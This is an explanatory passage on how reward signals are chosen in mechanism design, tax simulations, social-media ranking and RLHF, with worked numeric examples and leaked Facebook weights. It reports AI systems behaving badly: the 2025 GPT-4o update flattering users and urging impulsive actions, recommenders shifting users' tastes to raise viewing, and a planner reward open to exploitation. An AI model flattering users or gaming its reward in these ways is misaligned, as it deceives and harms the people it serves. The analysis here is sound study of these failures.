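Each rule has a drawback. Under strict egalitarianism, a player who puts in one coin gets back only 0.4, so players do better by keeping their coins and sharing in what the others put in, as D does. In a first experiment with 756 people, contributions under this rule fell over time. The libertarian rule gives players 1.6 coins for every coin they put in, which encourages contributions but lets the gap between the richest player and the others grow. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the poorer players learned to contribute more but the richest did not, which left less to share.

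RL needs far more games than people can play, so Koster and colleagues simulated the players. They trained neural networks on about 4,000 records from pilot games to predict how much a person would contribute next. They also needed a model of voting. In the pilot games, the best predictor of a vote was how much a player had received relative to the coins they started with. If $x$ is the difference between two rules in this relative payout, added up over ten rounds, the model gives

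$$P(\text{vote for the new rule}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-1.4x}}$$

Suppose a new rule pays a player four coins more over the whole game. For a player who starts each round with 4 coins, $x$ is 1 and the probability of voting for the new rule is 80%. For a player who starts with 10 coins, $x$ is 0.4 and the probability is 64%. The reward was the expected number of votes for the new rule over the liberal egalitarian rule, which had won a simulated tournament among the older rules and mixtures of them.

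Real votes therefore affected the reward only through a formula, in which giving a coin to a poorer player wins more votes than giving it to a richer one. This formula could have biased the result, but the researchers then tested the trained rule in elections with new players.

The trained rule resembles the liberal egalitarian one but adds a penalty for free riders. It pays people according to the share of their coins they put in, but pays almost nothing to anyone who puts in less than about half. The first three experiments had 4,776 participants in total. In a fourth, 61 former players trained for about an hour as referees and then divided the fund themselves, earning £2 for every vote they won.

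| Rival | Voters | Share for the trained rule |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 776 | 66.2% |
| Libertarian | 740 | 60.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 1,744 | 54.5% |
| Rule trained on simulated rational players | 736 | 57.2% |
| Human referees | 244 | 62.4% |

The narrow win over the liberal egalitarian rule came from games with less inequality. When everyone started with the same amount, the trained rule got 64.5% of the vote. In the most unequal games, where redistribution mattered most, it got 47.4%, which is not reliably different from a tie.

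### When simulated people behave differently

The rule trained on rational players is relevant to both experiments. Koster and colleagues trained it with simulated players who maximised their own earnings, instead of the networks that imitated people. When players started with unequal amounts, it paid nearly everything to the three poorer players. The real players who started with 10 coins soon stopped contributing, which left everyone with less, including the poorer players. When all players started with the same amount, the two trained rules were equally popular.

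The AI Economist's simulated workers are also rational maximisers. This is a reason to distrust its taxes when people start with unequal advantages, which is the situation taxes are meant for, though it doesn't show that the taxes would fail. Tacchetti and colleagues point out that results from such simulations are only as good as the underlying model of people and its fit to the data.

*LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to make simulated taxpayers more realistic. It simulates 100 workers whose incomes match US census data. A language model plays each worker from a short description, such as a 32-year-old entrepreneur who feels that higher taxes punish success. Another language model sets the taxes. Its instructions list earlier tax rates with the welfare they produced, and it proposes new rates without any change to its weights.

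According to the paper's abstract, the planner improves on the Saez formula, but the introduction claims only similar welfare. *TaxAgent* (2025) also tested a language model as a tax planner and reports that it produced the best outcome of four tax systems, with more equality than under Saez and little loss of productivity. Both results come from simulations.

Matching the census makes the workers' starting incomes realistic, but it provides no evidence about how many hours real people would work under a different tax. In one version of *LLM Economist*, a worker's utility also falls when the language model predicts that the worker would be dissatisfied with the tax. The measured welfare then depends partly on the model's predictions of what entrepreneurs or teachers would resent. Simulated workers can also vote to replace the planner after reading the candidates' platforms, but these votes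 give real taxpayers no influence over the result.

The planner's reward can also favor making people poorer, because it adds up each worker's utility divided by their income before tax. A worker with an income of 10 and a utility of 5 adds 0.5 to the total. If the income falls to 5 and the utility to 4, the same worker adds 0.8. Karten and colleagues report that incomes before tax stayed stable in their simulations, so the planner probably didn't exploit this, but the formula doesn't prevent it.

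### Three votes against one

Koster and colleagues' reward has the same weakness as a vote among the ambulance districts. A rule can win three votes to one by taking a lot from one player and giving a little to each of the other three.

The richest player had some protection because the others needed that player's coins. A rule that took too much from the richest player shrank the fund and lost votes. A minority with little to contribute would not have this protection. The experiments didn't test how such a minority would fare, because the player in the minority was never poorer than the other three.

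Koster and colleagues acknowledge the danger of a "tyranny of the majority", but argue that it is less acute in their game because disadvantaged people outnumber advantaged ones, as in real income distributions. For other uses, they suggest adding a reward term that protects minorities, much as laws often do, but they don't test one. A designer could, for example, subtract points whenever a player's payout falls below a floor. The designer would then have to choose the floor, which is the kind of decision that Koster and colleagues hoped to leave to voters.

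The researchers had already made several such decisions, including who could vote and that every vote counted equally. HCMD-zero, a follow-up by Tacchetti and colleagues, removes one of these decisions, the choice of rivals. It starts with a random rule, asks people to vote between two games played under it, trains a new rule on the results, and repeats the process. After about seven rounds, the rule was more popular than strong rules that people had devised. This makes the search less dependent on researchers' ideas, but a majority can still outvote everyone else.

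### What a vote in a short game expresses

The voting procedure was well designed. Players tried each rule for ten rounds before voting, then played four more rounds for money. Each rule's chance of being used in those four rounds equalled its share of the group's votes, so nobody could gain by misreporting their preference, as they could under the Borda rule.

But the players voted according to their own earnings. They knew whether they were rich or poor in the game, and the best predictor of their votes was how much they received for their position. A preprint of the study, *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), lists separate questions about which referee was fairer, which was better for the player and which was better for the majority. The reward used none of these answers. A player might well vote for the referee that paid them more and still think the other one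 was fairer.

The session also took only 20 to 30 minutes, and the players had no chance to persuade one another. Tacchetti and colleagues say that training on votes captures only a limited version of democracy, because it leaves out deliberation, institutions and representative leadership. The players' wealth was assigned at random, and people may feel differently about sharing money they have earned. Although the votes are good evidence of which rule players wanted for the next four rounds, they are weak evidence of how players think a society should share its wealth.

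Koster and colleagues recruited players only in the UK and the US, through two online platforms, so people elsewhere were left out. They recorded no personal information, so they can't say whom the players represented. They present their method as a way to develop policies, which elected representatives would then adopt or reject.

Everyone in the game also had coins to contribute, and everyone in the tax simulation could work. Neither included children, or adults too ill to earn anything. In the game, the penalty on free riders fell only on people who had chosen to put in less than half of their coins. A benefits system that copied the rule and measured contributions by earnings would also pay almost nothing to people who were unable to work.

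## Social media feeds: engagement as the reward

The players in the investment game tried two rules and then stopped to vote. But social media companies learn what users want mostly from their actions while scrolling, such as clicking, replying or watching a video to the end, which the industry calls engagement. A feed that ranks posts by expected engagement counts every click as a sign that the user wants more of the same.

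### From predictions to one score

Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Learned Ranking Function*, describe how large video platforms choose what to show. One program finds a short list of candidates. Another predicts what the user would do with each one, such as how likely a click is and how much watching would follow. The ranker then combines these predictions into a single score and sorts the list, and further rules may adjust the order, for example to add variety. Most companies use a formula such as

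$$\text{score} = w_1 s_1 + w_2 s_2 + \dots + w_k s_k$$

where each $s_i$ is a predicted behaviour and each $w_i$ is its weight. Wu and colleagues name Meta, Pinterest and the short-video company Kuaishou as examples.

Facebook's and Twitter's rankings sort posts by a fixed score, as do the alternative rankings that researchers have tried on real feeds. This is not RL, because nobody trains the ranker to increase total reward over time, but whoever sets the score's weights still decides what counts and how much. YouTube has also used RL, which chooses recommendations partly for their effect on what the user does later.

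### Reinforcement learning at YouTube and elsewhere

*Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen et al., 2018) describes the best-known example, a system tested in live experiments on YouTube and judged by viewing time. Like the sepsis systems, it had to learn from records of choices it had not made, in this case those of an earlier recommender.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* uses a simulation to show the problem with training a new recommender on an old one's records without correction. Ten items have rewards from 1 to 10, and the old recommender shows the worst item ten times as often as the best. The new recommender learns to recommend each item in proportion to its reward multiplied by how often the old one showed it, so the two middle items each get about 14% of recommendations and the best item gets 5%. If training gives more weight to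 records of items that the old recommender rarely showed, the new one finds the best item.

*Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (2019) describes a live test on YouTube of a method called *SlateQ*. YouTube's existing ranker scored videos by immediate engagement. SlateQ instead used the total engagement expected over multiple days, so the reward was still engagement, but over a longer period.

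Wu and colleagues' system, which YouTube launched on its watch page and later on its home and Shorts pages, has "user satisfaction on watches" as its main reward. It ranks each video by

$$\frac{p_{\text{click}}}{p_{\text{click}} + p_{\text{leave}}} \times (R_{\text{click}} - R_{\text{leave}})$$

where $p_{\text{click}}$ and $p_{\text{leave}}$ are the probabilities that a user who looks at the video clicks on it or leaves the page, and the $R$ terms are the total future reward in each case. Suppose a user's expected future satisfaction is 100 points if she clicks and 95 if she leaves, because she will probably come back through the home page. The click is then worth only 5 points. When the researchers counted leaving as worth nothing, the satisfaction that came from the watch page rose by 0.2%, but satisfaction across the whole platform fell by 0.46%. A reward that covered one page had led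 the system to take viewing from the others.

The first version improved the satisfaction metric by 0.21% over the old formula, and a better model of clicks added 0.66%. The system also has secondary objectives, which Wu and colleagues don't name. A program adjusts their weights to keep the trade-offs stable, so engineers no longer have to reset them after every change to the model. Engineers still choose how much of each objective the system must deliver.

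A reward meant to measure satisfaction may in practice be close to engagement. *Multi-Task Fusion via Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term User Satisfaction in Recommender Systems* (2022) defines the reward for a short-video app as a weighted sum of play time, completed videos, likes, shares and comments. The researchers set the weights by analysing how each behaviour relates to the time users later spend in the app, so a behaviour that made people happier but didn't bring them back would get little weight.

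### Facebook's points for meaningful interaction

In January 2018 Facebook announced that its News Feed would favour posts that lead to "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Mosseri (2018), in *Bringing People Closer Together*, gave examples such as a friend asking for advice and a news article that starts a discussion, and said that users would see less from publishers and businesses. Hagey and Horwitz (2021) recount in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* that Mark Zuckerberg cited research that watching passively was worse for well-being than interacting with people, and said he expected time on the platform to fall. According to internal documents, Facebook also made the change because comments, likes and reshares had declined throughout 2017 and staff feared that users might eventually leave.

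Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, reports the weights at launch:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Facebook counted a comment as significant if it contained at least five different words or similar units. It could then multiply the points by a figure for how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

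The company had just over a month to choose these numbers. It surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. It also used experiments that gave some posts extra likes or comments to predict how many more posts people would write in response. Findings about what users valued could conflict with findings about what made them more active. Many users put a low value on having their posts reshared, yet a plain reshare got five times as many points as a like. Jenna Burrell of the research group Data & Society criticised the research as limited because the document didn't mention asking people about the content of posts or comments.

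An invented example shows how these weights can affect a ranking. The percentages are the ranker's predictions for one user, and the last two columns add up the expected points.

| Post | Like | Angry reaction | Significant comment | All weights 1 | Facebook's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cousin's holiday photo | 20% | 0% | 1% | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| An attack on a politician | 4% | 6% | 4% | 0.14 | 1.54 |

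With equal weights the photo ranks first, but with Facebook's weights the attack scores three times as high as the photo. Most of the attack's points come from comments. Even if angry reactions had a weight of zero, the attack would score 1.24 and still rank first.

### What Facebook's researchers found

Facebook's own data scientists concluded that the change had "unhealthy side effects" on politics and news. They found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshares. In repeated surveys in summer 2018, many users said their feeds had got worse. Political parties in several European countries told the company they had changed what they posted. According to an internal report from April 2019, one Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the new ranking.

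These parties, like publishers that had lost traffic, had an interest in blaming Facebook, and their estimates don't prove that the ranking caused the change. But the incentive they describe is plausible, and it fits another internal memo, which found that posts linking to the publisher BuzzFeed got more clicks when they attracted more negative comments. The memo found the same pattern for many of the other publishers it examined. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026) compared feeds with a statistical forecast of what they would have contained without the update. Of the three ranking changes it studied, the 2018 one altered the mix of content most. The paper suggests that political content probably survived the cut in posts from public pages because it starts discussions so easily.

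The reports disagree about whether users spent less time on the platform. Hagey and Horwitz write that they did, as Zuckerberg had predicted, while Metz cites an internal note from 2019, according to which the change increased time spent on News Feed, daily users and revenue.

Starting in 2017, Facebook counted every reaction emoji, including "angry", as five likes, on the theory that choosing an emoji takes more effort and shows a stronger feeling. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) reports that Zuckerberg once encouraged users to click "angry" on things they disliked, although this would make Facebook show them more of the same. By 2019 the company's data scientists had confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation and low-quality news.

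Facebook cut the weight of an "angry" reaction to 4 in 2018, to 1.5 in 2020 and to zero in September 2020. Users then saw less misinformation and less graphic violence, and their activity didn't change. The improvement was probably small, because users clicked "angry" 429 million times a week. Even at five points each, these clicks would have produced about 2 billion points, against 63 billion from likes. Facebook changed other weights at the same time. Until then, a comment containing only a full stop had counted as much as 15 likes, and people posted such comments to push content up the feed.

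Other corrections conflicted with the company's goals. A part of the formula called "downstream MSI" raised a post's rank if people were likely to share or comment on it further along a chain of reshares. Facebook removed it for civic and health content in spring 2020 because tests showed that this reduced false content. When staff proposed going further, Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea but, according to an internal memo, would not launch it if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact." The score was supposed to stand for users' well-being, but it had become a target in its own right, and a fix for its side effects was not allowed to lower it materially.

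Facebook's representatives disputed much of this account. A spokeswoman told Metz that the company had done significant research on MSI, had tested several versions, and had already been counting likes, comments and shares. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that people will exploit any optimisation to some extent and that Facebook had a team to limit the harm. Another spokesman pointed out that partisan divisions in the US had been growing since long before Facebook existed. In *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*, Clegg (2021) denied that Facebook systematically ignored inconvenient research and accused the newspaper of quoting selectively, but he didn't discuss the weights. His complaint about selection is partly fair, since outsiders have seen only leaked documents, but Facebook doesn't publish the numbers that would let them check.

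### An audit of Twitter

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) measured the effects of Twitter's ranking without the company's help. At the time, the ranker predicted ten types of engagement, including replies, retweets and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 US users, who installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's ranking would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order, without knowing which list a tweet came from.

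The table shows how the ranked tweets differed from the most recent ones. The differences are in standard deviations, a measure of how much the answers about the most recent tweets varied.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
| Reader's anger | +0.27 |
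| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants such tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Twitter's ranking showed people angrier political tweets than they would have seen from the accounts they had chosen to follow, and they said they wanted those tweets less. The ranked tweets also made readers feel happier, by 0.12 standard deviations. In Twitter's internal tests, people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed than with one in date order.

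Participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and they had to consider each tweet instead of scrolling past it. The audit also can't show whether the feelings lasted. But comparing two lists for the same person answers the usual objection that angry people simply follow angry accounts.

Milli and colleagues then built a third list for each participant from the same twenty or so tweets. A tweet scored 1 if the person wanted to see tweets like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they didn't, and the ten highest-scoring tweets made the list. This list contained less anger and hostility than Twitter's. However, almost all of the reduction in hostility came from removing tweets that attacked the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common, and the list included fewer tweets from the other side overall.

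This result may depend on the small pool of tweets, half of which Twitter had chosen for engagement. People might welcome civil tweets from their opponents if the pool included any. In a variant, the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility. The resulting list contained much less hostility towards the other side, without showing readers more tweets from their own side. The researchers had to add that preference themselves, because users had rated the tied tweets as equally good.

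### What people click and what they say

Engagement ranking relies on what economists call revealed preferences, which are inferred from people's choices. Milli and colleagues' third list relies on stated preferences, which people report when asked.

Clicks and replies are ambiguous evidence of what users want, although the argument for relying on such revealed preferences is that actions take at least some time, while anyone can say in a survey that they want more documentaries. Users choose only among the posts the ranker displays, often in a fraction of a second. People also slow down to look at a car crash without wanting more crashes. A user may reply to a post because they enjoyed it, or because they felt they had to correct a lie about their town.

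Stated preferences allow for some reflection, but they also have faults. People may give the answer that sounds respectable, and in the kidney studies, careful people changed their answers from day to day. Sen's point about deprivation applies here too, since a user who has never seen a civil political feed may not ask for one. Someone can also sincerely say they want to read insults about their neighbours. A thumbs-up on a chatbot's answer has some of the faults of both kinds, because it is deliberate but usually hasty.

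Neither kind of evidence settles what a person values, and a disagreement between the two doesn't show which is wrong. A user who plans to watch lectures but watches football instead may have a weakness for football, or may have overestimated how much they want to study after work. More evidence can help, such as asking the user a week later whether the evening was well spent, but the answer covers only the feed's effect on the user and leaves out how the insults affected the neighbours.

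### Rewards that pay for changing people

Both kinds of preference can also change because of the feed. In an invented example, a user watches gardening videos for 6 minutes a week if the feed recommends them. If it recommends angry political videos, she watches for 2 minutes in the first week, but each week of them makes her watch 2 minutes more the next time, up to a limit of 12. Here is the total viewing time:

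| Period | Gardening every week | Angry politics every week |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 6 | 2 |
| 5 weeks | 30 | 30 |
| 10 weeks | 60 | 90 |

For a user who starts out preferring gardening videos to political ones, a ranker with a one-week horizon recommends gardening. An RL system that maximises viewing over ten weeks recommends politics, because it collects more reward once her tastes have changed. The system can learn to do this without any concept of manipulation if it has enough data to learn that users who see political videos watch more later.

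*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) proposes a way to detect this before a system reaches users. Researchers train a model on data to predict how preferences change in response to recommendations, then use it to simulate a new policy. They compare the resulting preferences with "safe" ones, such as those the user had at the start or would have developed with random recommendations, and subtract a penalty from the reward when the two differ. In the example, a designer who valued each week by the user's original tastes would score ten weeks of politics at 20 and ten weeks of gardening at 60. In the paper's experiments, preferences stayed much closer to the safe ones under systems with the penalty than under systems without it.

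It is hard to decide which changes are safe. If the second type of video were opera, the same numbers would describe someone acquiring a taste she might be glad of, and protecting her original tastes would prevent that. Random recommendations are a more permissive standard, but they are arbitrary too. The paper also acknowledges that there is no ground truth for human preferences, so researchers can only check whether the model predicts behaviour.

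It is unclear how much this happens on real platforms. YouTube trains Wu and colleagues' system on the past few days of viewing, which would make it hard for the system to exploit a change that takes months. But a company can produce the same effect without RL by testing many rankings and keeping the one that brings the most users back.

### Surveys, controls and approval across divides

Companies already use some alternatives to pure engagement. YouTube has long used signals from user surveys, as *Re-Ranking News Comments by Constructiveness and Curiosity Significantly Increases Perceived Respect* (2024) notes. But Milli and colleagues point out that few users answer surveys or press buttons such as "do not recommend", so engagement remains the main signal.

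Meta lets users pick favourite accounts, unfollow people or hide them for a while. These controls apply to whole accounts, so a user can't choose to see fewer angry posts from a friend. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) describes a tool by Kolluri and colleagues that goes further, letting people re-rank their feeds by 78 values, such as wisdom and usefulness. Tools like this give users a direct say in the weights, but only if they are willing to set them.

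Another approach, called bridging, favours posts that people on both sides of a divide approve of. Suppose 90% of Democrats and 10% of Republicans would value a post that attacks a Republican senator, while 45% of each would value one that explains the new school budget. The attack has the higher average, 50% to 45%, but the budget post has the higher minimum, 45% to 10%. Bridging resembles ranking by the minimum, with political groups in place of the ambulance districts, and it also depends on which groups the designer includes. A post about wheelchair access might matter a lot to a few people but rank low because it bores the average member of both parties.

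Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran the largest test of such ideas. From September 2024 to February 2025, covering the US presidential election, a browser extension altered what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, X and Reddit. Some kept the normal feeds and the rest got one of five alternatives:

- moving up posts with qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning
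- doing the same while moving down insults and outrage
- replacing political posts with ones that challenge stereotypes of the two parties
- replacing political posts with ones that a language model expected both average Republicans and average Democrats to value
- adding news from credible sources across the political spectrum

Taken together, the five rankings narrowed the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other one by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. In the US this gap has grown by about 0.6 points a year for four decades. Participants felt warmer towards the other side and also cooler towards their own. Taken separately, only two rankings produced a statistically significant reduction, the one that also moved outrage down and the one that added news. The estimated effect of ranking for approval by both parties, the purest form of bridging, was also a reduction,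 but it was not statistically significant. That ranking relied on a language model's guesses about how people would vote, so the test provides little evidence about what would happen if real Democrats and Republicans did the rating.

Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit but rose by 0.32 on X, so a ranking can reduce hostility without greatly reducing the time people spend on a platform. Users reported slightly worse experiences overall, mainly with the added news and the posts that challenged stereotypes. Stray and colleagues found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news or support for political violence. Polarization was one of ten main outcomes, and the effect on it was only just statistically significant, which would be weak evidence by itself.

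But other experiments support the same conclusion. The Decoder describes a study of 1,256 X users in which Piccardi and colleagues filtered hostile and antidemocratic posts out of some feeds and amplified them in others. Feelings towards the other party improved with the filter and worsened with the amplification, changing by about 2 points after ten days.

Earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram are the main contrary evidence. Researchers working with Meta removed reshares, switched users to a feed in date order or showed them less from like-minded sources, and none of these changes affected polarization. Removing reshares is close to what Facebook's staff had wanted, so the leaked research on bad content doesn't prove that the 2018 formula made individual users more hostile. The formula may still have changed what parties and publishers posted. An experiment that changes the feeds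 of a few thousand people can't detect that, because parties and publishers wouldn't change their posts for so small an audience.

This is also why such experiments reveal so little about people who aren't users. A Polish voter who has never opened Facebook still has to choose between parties that became more negative to do well there. To measure this effect, a company could change the ranking for a whole region, survey residents with and without accounts, and compare the region's politics with those of similar regions. A reward based on users' clicks or survey answers gives no weight to people without accounts.

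### What EU law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act, which became law in 2022, addresses some of these problems. Online platforms must explain the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions, including which criteria matter most and why. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer a version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling the user. A feed of followed accounts in date order, like the one Milli and colleagues used for comparison, is an obvious candidate.

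The duty to explain doesn't explicitly require a platform to publish its weights. Facebook could presumably have met it in 2018 by saying that comments count for more than likes because conversation is meaningful, without revealing that the ratio was 30 to 1. The option of a feed without profiling helps only people who choose it.

The largest platforms must also assess and reduce serious risks from their services, including risks to elections, public debate and mental health, and consider how their recommenders contribute. Regulators can demand an explanation of how a recommender works and how the company tested it, and approved researchers can request data to study these risks. Because these duties concern effects on society, they cover people without accounts, but the platform makes the first assessment of the harm itself.

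## Chat assistants: one reward model from many people's ratings

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude start out as language models that predict text. Their developers then use RL to make them helpful, which requires a score for every answer the model might write. Nobody can write a formula that identifies a good answer to any question, so developers train a reward model on people's judgements and use it to score answers. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers ask people directly which of two answers is better, rather than inferring what they want from clicks as social media companies do. But they usually pool everyone's judgements in one reward model, even though people disagree about what makes an answer good.

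### From comparisons to a reward

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual process. The developer first trains the language model on examples of good answers. People then compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. Finally, the developer uses RL to train the assistant to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

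The reward model normally relies on the Bradley-Terry formula from the kidney studies, with a learned score in place of the weighted features. If $r(x, y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

A lead of one point means a 73% chance of being preferred. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. If 55% of raters prefer the first answer, the best-fitting lead is ln(55/45), or about 0.2 points. The predictions depend only on differences between scores, so adding five points to every answer's score leaves them unchanged.

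The RL step then looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before RL. The KL divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the assistant's answers have moved from that model's, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving. The best policy multiplies the original probability of each answer by $e^{r/\lambda}$ and rescales the results so they add up to 1.

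Suppose the original model gave two answers equally often and 55% of raters preferred the first. With $\lambda = 0.05$, the trained assistant gives the first answer 98% of the time, so a slim majority of raters can determine what nearly every user sees.

### Thumbs-up as a reward

In April 2025, OpenAI changed the mix of rewards used to train GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT, and withdrew the updated model within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals. They cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether users like them, and whether they follow the Model Spec, OpenAI's written description of how its models should behave. The signals' relative weights shape how the trained model behaves.

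The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons and changed how the model used memory and newer data. The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it favoured pleasing users over candour. Besides flattering them, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In an invented example, a user asks about a bad business plan:

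| Answer | Main signal | Thumbs signal | Total with 35% weight on thumbs | Total with 40% weight on thumbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Flattering | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.66 |

A small change in the weights reverses the ranking, and RL then shifts the assistant towards the flattering answer. This could explain how several changes that each looked beneficial in testing could together produce bad behaviour. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and doesn't report an experiment that separates the effect of the thumbs signal from that of the other changes.

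OpenAI's standard evaluations before the launch generally looked good, but none of them tracked sycophancy. The small share of users who received the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update anyway because of the positive signals from users. The company now calls this the wrong decision.

The A/B test was unlikely to catch the problem because it relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. A model trained to get thumbs-up ratings should do well on a test that counts them. The testers' unease was better evidence because it didn't depend on the same measure.

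The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It has since promised to test for sycophancy before launches, to treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a launch even when the A/B results look good, and to give more weight to testers' impressions.

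In an earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blames too much focus on short-term feedback and promises to weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily. That may help users who regret following flattering advice, but like surveys of social media users, it leaves out everyone else, such as a colleague in a quarrel where the assistant took the user's side. Ryan Lowe, formerly of OpenAI, considers any use of thumbs-up data risky, according to *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

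### When raters want different things

The thumbs signal would have caused problems even if all users had the same taste for flattery. Pooling ratings causes a separate problem when raters differ in ways that the reward model's inputs don't capture. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) call such differences hidden context in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They describe a chatbot that advises students on applying to college and learns from ratings by its customers, most of whom come from high-income families. These students would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

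The invented numbers below are how much each student benefits, on a scale from 0 to 10, from two answers, one about the grant and one about application essays. This assumes that a point means the same for everyone.

| Students | Share of raters | Grant answer | Essay answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-income | 80% | 6 | 7 |
| Low-income | 20% | 10 | 2 |
| Average benefit | | 6.8 | 6.0 |

High-income students gain one point each from the essay answer and low-income students lose eight, so the grant answer is better on average. But each comparison counts as one vote, however much the student gains or loses, and the essay answer wins 80% of them. The Bradley-Terry model therefore scores the essay answer higher by ln(80/20), or about 1.4 points. If the original model gave the two answers equally often and $\lambda$ is 0.3, the trained assistant mentions the grant only 1% of the time.

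Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the learned scores rank answers in the same order as the Borda count, the voting rule that the food charity used. With more than two answers, this order can differ from majority rule. An answer's Borda count here is its average chance of being preferred to another answer. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs and a reward model that can give any answer any score.

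An invented example with three answers shows how this can go wrong even when the majority is right about every pair:

| Answer | Benefit to 60% of raters | Benefit to the other 40% | Average benefit | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 3 | 7.2 | 60% |
| B | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 70% |
| C | 0 | 4 | 1.6 | 20% |

A beats both B and C with 60% of the vote and has the highest average benefit. But B gets the highest reward because everyone prefers it to C. Without C, A would get the highest reward. The ranking of two good answers can therefore depend on which bad answers the developer included, and no rater would think of that choice as part of their vote.

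Pooled ratings generally still produce the ranking by average benefit if the disagreement is like random noise that affects every answer in the same way. Giving the reward model information about the relevant difference also helps, since a chatbot with access to students' family incomes can mention the grant to those who need it. But Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when the difference stays hidden, no deterministic method can always recover that ranking from these comparisons. They also warn that giving more weight to strong feelings can be dangerous, because some people have extreme preferences. Under the Borda count, raters can also gain by misreporting their preferences, as in the example of the pantry and the shelter.

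Their own method has the reward model predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. A wide range suggests that a hidden difference matters. They tested it on a public dataset in which some raters had judged how helpful an answer was and others how harmless. They also measured how often each reward model scored a harmful answer higher than a safe one on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get harmful answers out of an assistant.

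| Reward model | Prefers the harmful answer | Agrees with raters on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on helpfulness ratings | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Trained on harmlessness ratings | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Trained on both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Range of scores, judged by the low end | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Judging each answer by the low end of its range roughly halved the pooled model's failures but lowered helpfulness by two percentage points. This method didn't require a record of which question each rater had answered. It was still worse at avoiding harmful answers than the model trained on harmlessness alone, so a developer who has that record should use it.

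### Two conditions a fair rule should meet

Social choice theorists often judge a voting rule by axioms, conditions that a reasonable rule should satisfy. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) applied two of them to reward models. Pareto optimality requires that if every rater prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer gets the higher reward. Pairwise majority consistency requires the reward model to produce the ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair of answers, if such a ranking exists and the model can produce it.

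The Bradley-Terry model and a broad family of similar methods fail both. The proof assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features of each answer and that each rater also ranks answers by such a sum, with their own weights.

A reward model can contradict all of its raters. Suppose the features are detail and clarity. A majority likes both but cares most about clarity, while a minority dislikes detail and doesn't care about clarity. Answer B is almost the same as answer A but very slightly clearer and less detailed, so everybody prefers B. However, most of the comparisons are between answers that differ a lot, and the two groups disagree about those. The weights that best fit these large, disputed differences can get the small, undisputed one wrong by favouring detail over clarity, which gives B the lower score.

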